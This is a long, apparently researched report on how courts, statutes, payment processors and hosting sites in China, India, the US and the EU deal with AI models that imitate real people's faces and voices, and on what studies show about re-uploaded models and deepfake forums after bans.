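China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has the kind of broad likeness right that Denmark is considering. Article 1019 forbids anyone to make, use or publish a person's portrait without consent, and specifically mentions forgery using information technology. Article 1023 applies the portrait rules to voices where they fit. The Code dropped an older Chinese statute's requirement of a profit motive, so a hobbyist could not defend an upload by saying it was free. Article 1019 covers making a portrait as well as publishing it, so even a private picture can be a violation, subject to exceptions such as personal study and art appreciation.

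The Beijing Internet Court applied these rules to a cloned voice in April 2024. A voice-over artist surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company that used them to build a text-to-speech product. Yin later heard her voice narrating works she had never recorded. The court held that her right extended to the synthetic voice because listeners could recognise her from its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. The media company's copyright in the recordings did not include permission to clone her voice.

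The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay Yin 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The company whose app offered the voice had to apologise but owed no damages, because it had bought the product from a supplier and was not at fault. For models, this suggests that a person who builds an imitation of somebody faces more legal risk in China than a business that passes it on without fault. However, the case concerned a product that ran as a service, not a downloadable file.

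The best-known ruling on adapters concerns a fictional character, the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The company that held the Chinese rights to Ultraman sued a Hangzhou business whose website let users upload pictures, train a LoRA adapter on them and share the result. Users had made Ultraman adapters, which others used to generate new pictures of the character. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the rights holder in September 2024, and an appeal court upheld the judgment that December.

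The court held the website liable for helping users infringe, not as the direct infringer, because the users had supplied the pictures and trained the adapters. It found that the operator should have known about the infringement because Ultraman was famous, the infringing pictures and adapters were easy to see on the site, and the operator made money from the service and could have taken simple precautions. The court ordered the operator to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, around $4,000.

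A singer suing a Chinese model-sharing site could use most of that reasoning. The Civil Code's rules on online services cover personality rights as well as copyright, and they make a service jointly liable if it knew or should have known of a user's violation and did nothing. A page of adapters sorted by celebrities' names would be strong evidence that the operator should have known. The reasoning applies less well to a site that only stores files for download, because the Hangzhou site did more to help its users by also training the adapters and generating the pictures on its own machines.

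In an earlier case, users of a bookkeeping app had created "AI companions" with the name and photographs of a well-known television host. The operator argued that the users had uploaded everything. The Beijing Internet Court held the operator liable as a provider of the content because it had designed the feature and its rules to encourage users to build such characters. A site that ran contests or paid rewards for popular celebrity adapters would risk liability on similar grounds.

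China also regulates the service directly. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023, require providers of face- and voice-editing functions to prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice they are editing and to obtain that person's separate consent. Providers don't have to check that users did so. A company can build the prompt into its app, but someone running downloaded weights will see it only if their software includes it.

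### Indian orders against unnamed defendants

India has no statute on the right of publicity. Its judges have built a "personality right" from the constitutional right to privacy, the tort of passing off and performers' rights, mostly in urgent orders for film stars and singers. These cases are often brought against unknown defendants, whom Indian lawyers call "John Doe" or "Ashok Kumar".

In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred named and unknown defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase, including with AI, and told domain registrars to lock websites that used his name. In September 2025, in an order for the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, the same court required Google to remove listed links within 72 hours and disclose what it knew about the people behind them. It also directed government departments to have the links blocked.

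Celebrities ask for orders like these because of how Indian law protects intermediaries, which include websites that host other people's material. The Supreme Court held in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) that an intermediary loses its protection only if it ignores a court order or a government notice, so a letter from the singer's lawyers is not enough. Since amendments in February 2026, intermediaries have had three hours to act on an official order, down from 36.

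The Bombay High Court has applied personality rights to AI tools as well as to pictures and recordings. In July 2024 it granted the playback singer Arijit Singh an interim order against companies whose AI tools converted any voice into his. The judge took the view that making such a tool available without the celebrity's permission violates personality rights. The court took the same view in September 2025 in the singer Asha Bhosle's case, where the defendants included an American company, Mayk.

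That reasoning would easily cover the singer's adapter, which the hobbyist made to turn any prompt into a picture of her. Read literally, it might also cover a voice-cloning program that can imitate a celebrity from a short clip. But the tools in the court case offered the singers' voices ready-made, so the developer of a general speech model could argue that the ruling does not apply.

Indian orders are fast, but they are weak precedents because judges usually grant them at the start of a case, often before the defendants have appeared, and many of the cases never reach a full trial. Some judges are more careful. In 2024, the Delhi High Court granted much of a similar order sought by the actor Jackie Shroff, but it would not restrain the maker of a humorous video compilation without first hearing his side.

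### Foreign uploaders and hosts

Suppose the hobbyist lives in Ohio and uploads the adapter to an American model-sharing site. The table shows what each law covers and whether it could apply to him or to the site. The entries for China and India are based partly on analogy.

| Law | Supplying a model file | Keeping the file | Foreign uploader or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| English offence on undressing tools | Yes, if it is for making intimate images | No | For acts abroad, only UK nationals and organisations |
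| UK offence on child abuse image-generators, not yet in force | Yes, if made or adapted for that purpose | Yes | For acts abroad, only UK nationals and organisations |
| EU ban on systems making intimate images | Yes, if the file counts as a system on the EU market | No | Yes, for a provider who places a system on the EU market |
| Danish draft | No, only imitations | No | Only if a court has jurisdiction |
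| Chinese Civil Code | Probably, as help to users who violate the right | No | Possible on paper |
| Indian High Court orders | Sometimes, for tools offering a celebrity's voice | No | Yes, mainly through large platforms |

The English offence has limited reach abroad. Someone who does everything outside the country commits it only if they are a British national or an organisation formed under British law. A prosecutor could argue that the hobbyist "supplies" the file in England whenever someone there downloads it, but few would try to extradite an American on that theory. A site that stores the file is exempt if it doesn't know what the file is and removes it promptly on finding out.

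The EU's rule has the widest formal reach, because the AI Act applies to a provider wherever it is based. EU product law covers online offers that target people in the Union, and prices in euros or advertisements in German would be evidence of targeting. The threat of a fine works on companies with European customers or offices, but has much less effect on operators who hide their identity. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported, the day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too soon to judge the law, but those sites are the easiest to act against, since regulators can find them with a search engine.

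Chinese courts normally apply the law of the place where the injured person lives in cases about online violations of personality rights. A singer in Shanghai could therefore sue an uploader in Ohio under the Civil Code, but would have trouble collecting damages there. The authorities can also take the blunter step of blocking a foreign service inside China.

US courts may also refuse to enforce a foreign court's order, and several of the largest model-sharing sites are based in the United States. In 2001 a federal judge in California refused to recognise a French order against Yahoo because it conflicted with the First Amendment, although an appeals court later dismissed the case on other grounds. A civil order to remove an adapter that a satirist was using might also conflict with the First Amendment.

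Indian courts can enforce orders against foreign companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon mainly because those companies want to keep doing business in India. In *Swami Ramdev v. Facebook* (2019), the Delhi High Court ordered platforms to remove material worldwide if it had been uploaded from India, but only to block Indian users' access if it had been uploaded from abroad. Under that approach, the Ohio hobbyist's adapter would be blocked for users in India but stay available elsewhere, and people in India could still reach it with software that hides their location.

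## What makes a model-sharing site remove a model of a real person?

The singer doesn't have to find the hobbyist or win a lawsuit if the model-sharing site agrees to remove the adapter. American law seldom forces a site to remove a model. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people in 2025, most immediately because payment companies required it.

### Section 230 and the right of publicity

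Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a website as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site, even if the site ignored her complaints. If the singer sued the site under section 3344, the site would claim the same protection because the hobbyist provided the adapter.

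The protection does not apply to "any law pertaining to intellectual property". That exception plainly covers copyright, but it was unclear whether it also covered the right of publicity, according to *Important Holding on Service Provider / Web Site Operator Immunity*, a blog post about the first major ruling on the question.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs, whose models had assigned it their publicity rights, sued two companies that supplied hosting and payment processing to websites that had allegedly copied its pictures. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal intellectual property, so Section 230 blocked the state publicity claim. In a passage that EFF (2007) quotes, the court reasoned that people in many states can view a website at once, and that no single state's definition of intellectual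 property should determine how far a federal immunity extends.

In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, disagreed. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, found a picture of her from a shop's security camera circulating online, including in a Facebook advertisement for a dating service. The majority noted that the exception refers to "any law", whereas Congress wrote "Federal" or "State" elsewhere in the same section when it meant only one. It also held that Pennsylvania's publicity statute is an intellectual property law, because it protects the commercial value of a person's identity much as trademark law protects a brand. One judge dissented.

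The singer's choice of court could therefore determine whether she can sue the site. In California, or in Idaho, where Civitai is based, *CCBill* would apply. In Philadelphia she could rely on *Hepp*, if the court had jurisdiction over the site. The appeals court that covers Tennessee does not appear to have decided the question, but the ELVIS Act calls its right a "property right", which would help her. New York's statute might not help her even under *Hepp*, because a federal judge there held in *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre* (2023) that sections 50 and 51 protect privacy, not intellectual property.

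Even if Section 230 gave the site no defence, the singer would still have to prove that the site used her identity or was responsible for the hobbyist's use of it.

A site also has weaker protection for content it helps make. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an image generator that Civitai ran on its site in 2023. If the stranger had used that generator, the singer could argue that Civitai helped make the picture.

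### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a crime and a duty to remove content, both limited to intimate images. Section 230 is no defence to the crime, because the crime is in section 223 of the Communications Act, and Section 230 expressly does not affect enforcement of that section.

The crime includes knowingly publishing a "digital forgery", a software-made intimate image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the person shown is an adult, the prosecutor must prove that she did not consent to publication and that the publisher harmed her or intended to. The law does not apply if the image shows something she voluntarily exposed in public or concerns a matter of public interest. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a child.

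A person convicted of the crime also forfeits property used to commit it. If the stranger published a nude fake of the singer, that could include his computer and the copy of the adapter on it. This is one of the few ways a court could take a downloaded model from someone under American law, but it requires a conviction for publishing an image.

The removal duty began on 19 May 2026. A covered platform must let people report intimate images of themselves that someone published without their consent. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. In guidance for businesses, the FTC suggests using hashes to stop removed images from reappearing, but the Act does not require platforms to prevent reappearance.

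Platforms have good reason to remove too much. The Act protects them from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith. It does not let the uploader file a counter-notice, and it sets no penalty for a false request.

Proskauer's *Take It Down Act Signed into Law* discusses whether the Act amounts to another exception to Section 230. Congress did not amend Section 230 to add an exception for the Act's removal duty, so a platform might try to use Section 230 as a defence. That defence would probably fail, because accepting it would leave the newer law with almost no effect.

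The Act probably covers model-sharing sites. It applies to public websites that exist mainly for users to post their own material, and its examples include messages, videos and games. Civitai fits that definition closely because it hosts large galleries of users' pictures. Hugging Face is a less certain case because its users mostly share models and datasets, but the definition does not seem limited to pictures and recordings, since it includes games, which are software.

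### Enforcement so far

The FTC has concentrated on large platforms and undressing sites. Its chairman wrote to 15 major companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, to remind them of the law, under which each violation can cost $53,088. The agency then sent warnings to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools (FTC, 2026). Neither Civitai nor Hugging Face was among the major companies it listed.

The warnings show how the agency interprets the Act. In its template for the letters, the FTC wrote that it had reason to believe the recipient was a covered platform and had failed to give people a way to request image removal. It did not tell the companies to withdraw the tools that made the images. The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act yet, but in September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which asks victims to report platforms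 that miss the deadline.

Prosecutors have also pursued people who publish images. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez, who allegedly posted thousands of fake sexual pictures and videos of celebrities, elected officials and people they knew (Justice Department, *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*).

In June 2026 the US government seized the domain names of CFAKE.com and a related site, which held hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, this was the first seizure under the Act. Italian police had reported the site to American investigators, who shared their evidence with France, where police arrested a person in Nice. The seizure made the pictures harder to find but did not affect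 the models that people had used to make them.

### Is an adapter an intimate image?

The removal duty clearly covers a nude preview image on the adapter's download page. Whether it also covers the adapter depends on the definition of "intimate visual depiction". The Act takes that term from the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, which limits the term to visual depictions of an identifiable person's nudity or sexual activity. That law takes "visual depiction" from the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, part of the law on child sexual abuse material, which defines it to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image".

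The singer could argue that those words describe an adapter, because software converts the file's numbers into her picture. Her argument would be strongest if the hobbyist had trained the adapter on nude images, so that the invented word alone produced one. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it held that a language model contained the lyrics it could reproduce.

But she would probably lose. A JPEG file always opens as the same picture, whereas an adapter helps to produce a different picture for each prompt. If the hobbyist trained it on photographs of her clothed, it does not depict nudity until someone asks for it. The definition of a digital forgery fits even less well, because it depends on how the depiction looks to a reasonable person who views it "as a whole", and nobody can view weights that way.

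A broad interpretation would also affect the law on child sexual abuse material, which uses the same definition and makes possession a crime. Tech Policy Press' *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* reports that researchers found abuse images in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, and argues that the law should reconsider how it treats weights that might contain them. If courts treated such weights as visual depictions, people who downloaded a popular image model for ordinary purposes might be in possession of illegal material. A judge would probably want clearer language from Congress before ruling that way.

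The site can therefore comply with the Act by deleting the nude preview and leaving the adapter online. Many sites would delete the whole page anyway because that is easier than deciding which parts are lawful.

### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The singer could use a broader law in Europe, the EU's Digital Services Act. It has applied in full since February 2024 and covers any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. A file of weights is information, so she would not have to argue that it is a picture. The Act applies to American sites that offer services in the EU, and fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

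Under the Act, a site that stores users' files is not liable for illegal ones it does not know about, but it must act quickly once it knows. Article 16 requires it to accept electronic notices from anyone. The singer would give the adapter's exact web address, explain why it is illegal, provide her name and email address, and confirm that she is acting in good faith. Her notice would count as proof of the site's knowledge only if a careful operator could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

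A nude preview would easily meet that condition, but an adapter advertised with ordinary portraits might not. She could cite the European Data Protection Board's view that a model tuned to mimic one person's voice contains personal data. The adapter's legality would still depend on whether the hobbyist had a lawful basis for using her photographs, and Article 16 does not require the site to answer that kind of legal question.

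A 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Russmedia*, could require sites to do more. Somebody had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the site's operator was itself responsible under data protection law. Before publishing an advertisement containing sensitive data, the operator had to check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent. The ruling concerned advertisements, but a court might apply the same reasoning to a site that hosts an adapter for making nude pictures of a named woman.

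The Digital Services Act also protects uploaders. A site that removes the adapter must normally tell the hobbyist why, even if it removed the file under its own terms rather than because of a law. All but the smallest platforms must also offer an appeal.

### What the sites' own rules say

A site can forbid much more than the law does, and a person who complains under its rules does not have to prove a legal claim. But moderators find models hard to judge. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), which examined incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, describes how AI systems can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it but may have to run an adapter to find out whose likeness it produces.

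Hugging Face has no general ban on models of real people. It named consent as a core value when it announced its content guidelines in 2023. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the rules forbid illegal material and sexual material involving minors, and uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their files to make harmful content. Anyone can report a model from its page, and an uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company's legal department. These rules would help the singer if the adapter's page showed nude images, but the moderator would have to use more judgment if it showed ordinary portraits.

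For years Civitai also allowed models of real people but banned sexual images of them. In 2023 its own generator began blocking prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. The block did not affect users who downloaded an adapter and ran it on their own computers. A repost of 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says that such policies did little to reduce the site's role in the spread of non-consensual sexual images.

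Civitai changed its rules twice in the spring of 2025. In April, under pressure from payment processors, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It still allowed models of real people, but stopped uploaders from earning money from them and made the models harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove every model and image of a real person, famous or private, even if the content was innocent. The ban included fan art of a film character with the actor's face, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Uploaders would have a short time to retrieve their files.

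Civitai said its ban on models of real people was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and that it had to finish making the change that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier. Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of the models to return. It does not appear to have lifted the ban since.

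The new rule made complaints simpler. The singer would only have to show that the adapter depicted her, not that the hobbyist had made money or posted anything sexual. A private person would have more trouble, because a moderator is unlikely to recognise her and the uploader has no reason to put her name on the file.

Tensor.Art, a site where people make images and share models, followed in July 2025. It announced that it was "temporarily" restricting models, tools and posts related to pornography or real celebrities, and blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. It is unclear whether the restriction still applies. As the report describes it, the rule protected celebrities, so it helped private people less than Civitai's rule did.

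### Complaints about singers' voice models

Record companies have mainly used copyright law against people who share voice models. In 2023, members of AI Hub, a Discord community, shared models of famous singers' voices and the recordings used to train them. The Recording Industry Association of America sent Discord a copyright complaint and obtained a subpoena for information about some of the users.

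Copyright was the more useful tool because Section 230 does not protect a host from federal copyright claims. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice also risks losing its safe harbour. But the RIAA's complaint applied more clearly to the shared recordings, which were copies anyone could play, than to the voice models. A court would have to decide whether a voice model contains a copy of anything. The singer might also need her record company's help, since the company often owns the recordings.

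Later that year, the RIAA named Voicify, a service that offered ready-made imitations of singers, in a submission to the US government about notorious markets for piracy. This time it alleged violations of both copyright and the right of publicity. Voicify renamed itself Jammable, and in 2024 the BPI, which represents British record companies, threatened to sue it. None of these complaints appears to have led to a ruling on whether sharing a voice model is unlawful.

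### Why payment companies had more influence

Civitai's ban went much further than either law the site cited. The table applies the rules to a download page that has both clothed and nude previews of the singer's adapter.

| Item | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Digital Services Act | Civitai's rule since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude preview | Remove within 48 hours of a valid request | Remove quickly after a valid notice | Banned |
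| Clothed preview | No duty | Remove if clearly unlawful | Banned |
| The adapter | Probably no duty | Remove if clearly unlawful | Banned |
| The general-purpose model it needs | No duty | Usually no duty | Allowed |

When Civitai announced the ban, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty was a year away, while the payment companies' deadline was that week. The AI Act's deepfake rules were even further off, and they require disclosure rather than removal. Civitai may have found it convenient to blame the payment companies for an unpopular decision, but Tensor.Art gave the same explanation two months later. Both sites faced an immediate loss if customers could no longer pay by card.

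Likeness law seems to have had very little influence on the ban. Civitai's announcement did not mention the right of publicity or Tennessee's tool provision, which had been in force for almost a year and was the American law that most directly covered the files the site was deleting. Laws on intimate images mattered more, though mostly because they made everyone involved more nervous. 404 Media said its own reporting on the site had also added to the pressure.

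Payment companies have had legal reasons for caution. In 2022 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim that Visa had conspired with the owner of Pornhub to profit from sexual videos of a child. Mastercard had already tightened its rules for adult sites in 2021, requiring them to verify the age and identity of everyone shown, review material before publication and let people appeal for the removal of videos of themselves. An adult site can ask performers for identification and a signed form, but Civitai had no comparable records for the thousands of actors and influencers whose faces strangers had used to train models, so a complete ban was the easiest way to satisfy a payment company.

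The same pressure would work less well on Hugging Face, which sells services to businesses and does not depend on adult material. This may help explain why users could re-upload some of the deleted models there. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the company did not answer questions about whether it planned to moderate them.

Critics object that payment companies are acting as judges without any of a court's safeguards. 404 Media called them "the ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily share online. A hobbyist whose adapter is removed may never learn which company objected or what rule it applied. The Digital Services Act may entitle him to an explanation from the site, but it does not let him appeal to the payment company. He also cannot rely on the First Amendment, because it restricts the government and not private businesses.

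Civitai's April rules show how far this influence can extend. Along with sexual material, they banned pictures of hypnosis and of guns pointed at people, even though most such pictures are lawful and need not show a real person. The May ban also removed lawful work, including harmless fan art and models people had made of themselves.

The objection is weaker for an adapter of the singer made without her consent. She had no hearing before the hobbyist uploaded it, and a lawsuit could take years while strangers kept downloading the file. Requiring proof of consent would be fairer than banning models of all real people, because she could publish a model of herself or license one to fans. The requirement would not help a satirist who wanted a model of a politician, since the politician would be unlikely to agree.

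## What happens to a model after it is removed?

When Civitai deleted its models of real people in 2025, users kept the copies they had saved and could upload them to other sites. If the singer gets her adapter removed, how much that helps her depends on how many people already have the file and how easily others can still get it.

Researchers have counted the models available before the ban, the paid requests for new ones, the copies on other sites, and the posts on forums that share sexual fakes. None of them tracked a group of models to see whether people used them less after removal.

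### Celebrity models before the ban

Hawkins and colleagues collected data on every model that Civitai uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, before the ban. The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each.

The 100 most popular models accounted for only about a tenth of those downloads, so Civitai would have left most of the downloading unaffected if it had removed just these models.

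The models came from 2,804 uploaders, one of whom posted 975. About half posted a single model each, so the other half supplied about 96% of the collection. A site could therefore slow the supply considerably by closing the accounts of frequent uploaders, at least until they opened new ones.

To learn whom the models depicted, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. They discarded files that hardly anyone had downloaded and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. Of these, 2,083 were made to imitate identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Only 197 of the 2,083 were on Hugging Face.

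The count of 34,439 depends on uploaders tagging their models accurately, and it leaves out files that people made at home or shared privately. Download counts are also a poor measure of harm, because one person might never open the file and another might make thousands of pictures with it.

### Paying for a new model

Even if no copy of a removed adapter survives, somebody can train another. On Civitai, users could commission one through "bounties", public requests that offered a reward for a model or picture. When the feature was new, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that at least one request concerned a private person with no significant online presence.

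For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Most (2,984) asked for LoRA adapters. They used a language model to find requests to imitate real people, and one researcher checked the results by hand. They confirmed 323 such requests, of which 289 concerned women and 31 concerned men.

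The average reward across all bounties was between $5 and $6. The researchers give no separate average for adapters depicting real people, and some requesters arranged extra payments in the comments, so the price of an adapter may have been higher. It was still low enough that a determined user could replace a deleted file. The buyer could also share the new adapter with any number of others for free.

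The most active 20% of the people who requested models or pictures of real people posted about 56% of those requests.

Civitai banned bounties for likenesses of real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned models of real people, but users kept posting the bounties. The site had also been adding a notice to these requests that only non-sexual images were allowed. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones, where it mattered more. Civitai enforced its rules so unevenly that we can infer little from these continued requests about what a well-enforced ban would achieve.

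In four cases, the requester said the pictures were of themselves or their spouse. One said so only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody on the site could verify these statements, and a spouse who had not agreed had no way to say so.

### The copies on Hugging Face

In early May 2025, Civitai users began organising to save models, and they sped up after the site announced its ban later that month. By the middle of the year, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, which did not respond to several requests for comment.

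404 Media found copies of at most about a tenth of the 50,000 or more models that Civitai had deleted. The share that survived could be much larger, because the count covered only one site and left out files on private computers.

The people who re-uploaded the models gave them names such as "LORA" or "Test model". Visitors could not tell from the page whom a file imitated, and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find it. This hides the file from casual users and from the person it depicts. If the singer searched the site for her own name, she could easily conclude that nobody had re-uploaded her adapter.

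Hugging Face has no general ban on models of real people. However, Hawkins and colleagues quoted its rule against content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented" and thought such models probably violated it. Most of the copies depicted famous women, but two depicted Vladimir Putin, and a satirist might have good reason to imitate him.

### Copies across eight sites

Wang, Xu and Lin looked for copies more widely in *Monet* (September 2026), searching eight sites for image models advertised for harmful purposes. They counted a model as harmful if it offered something that at least one of the seven sites with published content rules prohibited or restricted, so some of the models were allowed on the sites that hosted them. The eighth site, an archive that lists models from elsewhere, publishes no content rules.

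The researchers used 99 search terms, such as "nudify" and "weapon", and had a language model read the pages that came up. As of May 2026 they had identified 23,947 models, counting each version and copy separately. About three-quarters involved sex or nudity, and more than a third involved copyright or trademark infringement, often of fictional characters. Only 935 were models of real people.

The number of celebrity models may well have fallen sharply after the bans, but these two studies cannot show by how much. Those 935 are 97% fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues counted, but the studies used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a particular tag, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for words associated with harm, which an ordinary page for a celebrity adapter may not contain. Wang and colleagues' language model also missed some real people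 whose names uploaders had misspelled on purpose.

Wang and colleagues report that 9,760 of the models, or 40.76%, were mirrored, meaning copied from a listing on another site. The archive accounts for most of these, because all 8,318 of its entries are copies by design. On the other seven sites, 1,442 of 15,629 models, about 9%, were labelled as copies. Sites also mirror models to enlarge their own catalogues, so a copy does not necessarily mean someone was trying to get around a ban.

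A more direct sign of evasion is that 997 models were still reachable through the archive after Civitai had removed them. They made up 12% of the archive's entries and 4% of the whole sample. This count includes all kinds of harmful models, not just celebrity adapters.

It also does not show what proportion of removed models survive. If Civitai deleted a model that nobody had saved, the model would not appear on any of the eight sites, so the researchers could not have counted it. They would have needed a complete list of Civitai's deletions to calculate a survival rate.

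The study does show how quickly people can copy models. Civitai announced stricter content rules on 23 April 2025, and 79% of the archive's models dated to that month arrived the next day. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Civitai did not ban depictions of real people until late May, so those numbers do not measure the effect of that ban.

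The researchers recommend that sites share identifiers of the models they remove, such as hashes, so that a file banned on one site is easier to detect on another. Altering a file defeats an ordinary hash, but many people who re-upload models would not bother. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to just 424 accounts, so a host that wanted to remove the files could start with a manageable list of accounts.

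### Forums after a new law and a shutdown

On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether the two events together reduced activity on three other forums. They named only 4chan and called the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

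The difficulty in such a study is estimating what would have happened otherwise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison from things the event should not have affected. Each forum had sections for other kinds of pornography. The researchers looked for a weighted mix of those sections whose activity had closely matched that of the section for fakes before the House vote. They then assumed that the match would have continued, and calculated the gap for each week *t*:

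gap(*t*) = *Y*(*t*) − [*w*₁*X*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*X*₂(*t*) + …]

Here *Y* is activity in the section for fakes, each *X* is activity in another section, and the weights *w* are zero or positive and add up to 1. If the gap stays near zero after the vote, the events made no visible difference, while a negative gap means activity fell below the level predicted from the other sections.

The researchers checked their results by repeating the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted that one. They ranked the sections from the largest departure from prediction to the smallest, and divided a section's rank by the number of sections compared to get its p-value. With ten sections on 4chan, the lowest possible p-value was 1/10, or 0.100.

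| Forum and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
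| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

The increase in posts was about a third of the average weekly total in 4chan's request section and about half in Website A's section for fakes. In Website B's "AI-generated" section, the change was about a ninth of the weekly total. The changes in Website B's "Fakes" and "Celebrities" sections could easily have been due to chance.

The 4chan figure covers every post in a section where people ask others to find or make sexual material. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts and classified 86% as requests for sexual fakes. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, often described as the requester's girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate.

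Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved instead of declining. Their results rule out a large fall on these three forums but are weaker evidence that the law and the shutdown caused the rise. On Website A, activity began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to new British rules on online safety. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April because of an unrelated incident, which makes the following weeks harder to interpret.

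Better technology could also explain part of the increase. If image generators improved during 2025, more people would have posted AI-made pictures whatever Congress did, and sections for ordinary photographs would not have grown in the same way. The synthetic control estimate would then include those extra AI-made pictures in the effect of the law and the shutdown.

Former MrDeepfakes users probably do not account for all of the rise. That site had about 48,700 posts over roughly seven years, or about 134 a week on average. The gap on Website A alone was more than five times that. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average when it closed, but much of the extra activity on the forums must have come from new people or new habits.

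The study counts posts and contributors, so it provides little evidence about model files. A person who posts a fake may have made it with an adapter, a hosted undressing service or a photo editor, so use of downloaded adapters could have fallen while the number of pictures rose. The data also end on 30 September 2025, so they cover the first months of the criminal ban but not the duty to remove images on request, which platforms had to meet nearly eight months later. That duty may make little difference on Website A, which did not appear to honour removal requests of any kind.

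According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, some earlier studies of closing online communities found that bans reduced activity and abuse on the site that imposed them, while others found that users regrouped in less visible places. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. In 2018 two large sex-advertising sites closed shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking, and within months advertisements and visits had increased on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law.

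### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

A developer can also try to take back its own model. According to Microsoft's code-sharing page for the project, *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released a speech model on 25 August 2025 that could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the text-to-speech code because it had found people using the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", though it gave no examples.

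In an earlier version of that notice, Microsoft (2025) set itself a harder goal, saying it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could be confident of that once other people had the weights, and the company later removed the sentence.

Microsoft kept the smaller of the model's two versions available. The documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, lists the larger version as "Disabled" but links to the weights of the smaller one. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face still offered the smaller version in 2026 and showed about 35,100 downloads, a figure that normally covers one month. Microsoft also released a new speech model for live use in December 2025.

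Users had backed up the project before Microsoft posted its notice. In 2026, other people still offered copies of the larger version, which can clone a voice from a recording. The recall would at most have delayed a stranger who wanted to imitate the singer.

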